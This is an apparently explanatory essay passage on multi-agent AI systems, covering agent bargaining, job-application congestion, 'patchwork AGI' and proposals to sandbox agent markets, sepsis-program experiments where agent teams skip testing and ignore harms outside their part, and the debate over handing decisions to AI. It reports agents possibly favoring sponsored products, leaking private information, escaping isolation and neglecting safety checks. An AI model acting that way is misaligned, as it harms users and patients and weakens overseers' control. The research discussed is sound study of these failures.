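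Even when agents make bargaining easy, people can still gain by understating what a deal is worth to them. Every resident will enjoy the quiet no matter who pays for it, so each has a reason to tell an agent to offer only $2. If they all do, the offers total $400 and the deal fails, however good the agents are at negotiating.

An agent also has to know what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be easier for an agent selling a house, whose user mainly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, than for one representing a buyer, who may care about dozens of things. The agent must recognize when to stop and ask, and resist manipulation by the other side. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that the user may have no way of checking whether the agent favors sponsored products or keeps private information confidential.

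Some problems appear only when nearly everyone has an agent. If 100 people each apply for ten of 100 available jobs, each job gets ten applications on average. If agents let everyone apply for every job, each job gets 100 applications, but the number of jobs stays the same. Anyone who sends fewer applications while the others send more is less likely to be hired. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and also warn that agents could make prices harder to compare. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

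According to evidence from the job market, an algorithm's help with application essays can considerably raise a person's chances of being hired. But if an employer has only one job to offer, one applicant's gain may be another's loss, so these results don't show whether the market as a whole works better.

### Patchwork AGI

A network of agents that hire one another could have abilities that none of its members has. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI may first appear in this form, which they call patchwork AGI. The idea draws partly on Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, but the paper focuses mainly on networks that become general without anyone planning it.

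Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the order and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Shared technical standards let agents from different companies find and work with one another. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to divide work this way because the most powerful models are too expensive for most jobs and specialists are cheaper.

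AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and it might arrive without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest detecting it by watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognition. Some of the members could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network patchwork AGI, though in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

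A network of agents is a natural candidate for AGI under definitions that require expert skill in many fields, but whether it counts as "an AI system" depends on where one draws its boundary. If the network includes every agent that anyone could hire, its range of skills may be enormous even though no user can combine them all. A fair comparison with a person would require the network to take on an unfamiliar job, find the right members and finish the work without an outside organizer.

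The network also has to be reliable. If each of four steps in the financial report succeeds 95 percent of the time and nobody catches any mistakes, the whole report will be right about 81 percent of the time. With twenty such steps, the figure falls to about 36 percent.

Part of the argument is weaker than it was in December 2025, when Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models could not complete software tasks longer than three hours. Individual models have since become more capable and general, so there are fewer gaps for specialists to fill. The argument about cost still holds. Companies can also run many copies of one general model and give each a different job. Tomašev and colleagues see copying as an advantage because copies of one model are less likely to work at cross-purposes.

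To make such networks safe, they propose keeping agents in markets that are separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. People would check the agents' outputs before they affected the outside world. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that separation is to maintain, since the agents involved were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Why groups of agents can do worse than one

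Copies of a model may make the same choice when they ought to make different ones. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared services that could complete eight of their requests. They left some of this capacity unused, even when they had seen evidence that more was available. With two of the models, groups wasted less capacity when each agent's prompt contained a different number than when all nine prompts contained the same number, although the agents chose each service about as often overall in both cases. The different numbers presumably kept the agents from all choosing the same service at once.

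Agents in a team may also neglect problems that they would deal with if they were working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had single agents and teams write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

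(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to decide which target to miss, and by how much. Each team consisted of a manager that divided up the work and eight programmers that each wrote one part. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. For two weaker models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model worked alone did not predict how well it would work in a team.

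Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a crowd often fail to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix a problem they noticed if it was outside their own part. Across all the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 3.9 points.

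This is good evidence but not proof, since whatever made an agent skip the tests could also have made its program worse in other ways. The language model used to identify these behaviors in the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, though it had to support its judgments with quotations. On the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable solution was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write out the safety requirements before work began. Teams organized this way scored 31.8 points higher than ordinary teams on the sepsis task. The written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious without making them check more. Greater caution isn't always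 better, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case at four times the permitted cost. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

The agents in those teams at least shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and had the users compete for a shared resource. They compared these groups with a single agent serving all the users, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The table shows results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is the success rate for urgent appointments.

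| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers share a queue before a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged shared meals and trips. A single agent honored a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as separate agents did.

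The causes differed. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that took any action fell from 82 to 25 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The agents usually had the information they needed. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80 percent of the cases that Opus 5 missed.

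The personal assistants failed partly because they didn't read their messages in time. A request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed runs with Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they reran them unchanged. At the clinic, explicit instructions about booking and follow-through raised the separate agents' success rate to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, higher than a single agent's rate without those instructions.

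Human organizations use these kinds of solutions too, such as job descriptions, standard procedures and forms that someone must read before signing. That supports Farrell and colleagues' advice to study AI alongside older institutions, even though the systems here are agents. The comparison between one agent and many is also limited, because the single agent saw everyone's requests. That is fine for a clinic, but a landlord and a tenant in a dispute would probably not want to confide in the same agent.

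### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that month in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

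Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

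Amodei's distinction answers part of the charge. Driving is life-critical, but the passenger chooses the destination, legislators set the speed limit, and courts decide who pays for a crash. Someone can want machines to drive cars and still want people to make the laws. The views of some employees also don't establish what their company intends.

The distinction is harder to apply when a task includes a choice between people's interests. Writing the sepsis program was a task, but no program could meet both targets, so it also involved deciding how many missed cases to accept to save money. The rules for allocating kidneys involve a similar choice. A more capable AI could predict more accurately how many years of life each rule would save, but that would not settle how to weigh a young patient's extra years against an older patient's longer wait.

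People can delegate the work and still make such choices themselves. A hospital board could decide what share of sepsis cases it was willing to miss, publish the figure, and have software sort patients accordingly. If the board told the software only to balance safety against cost, it would be delegating that decision too.
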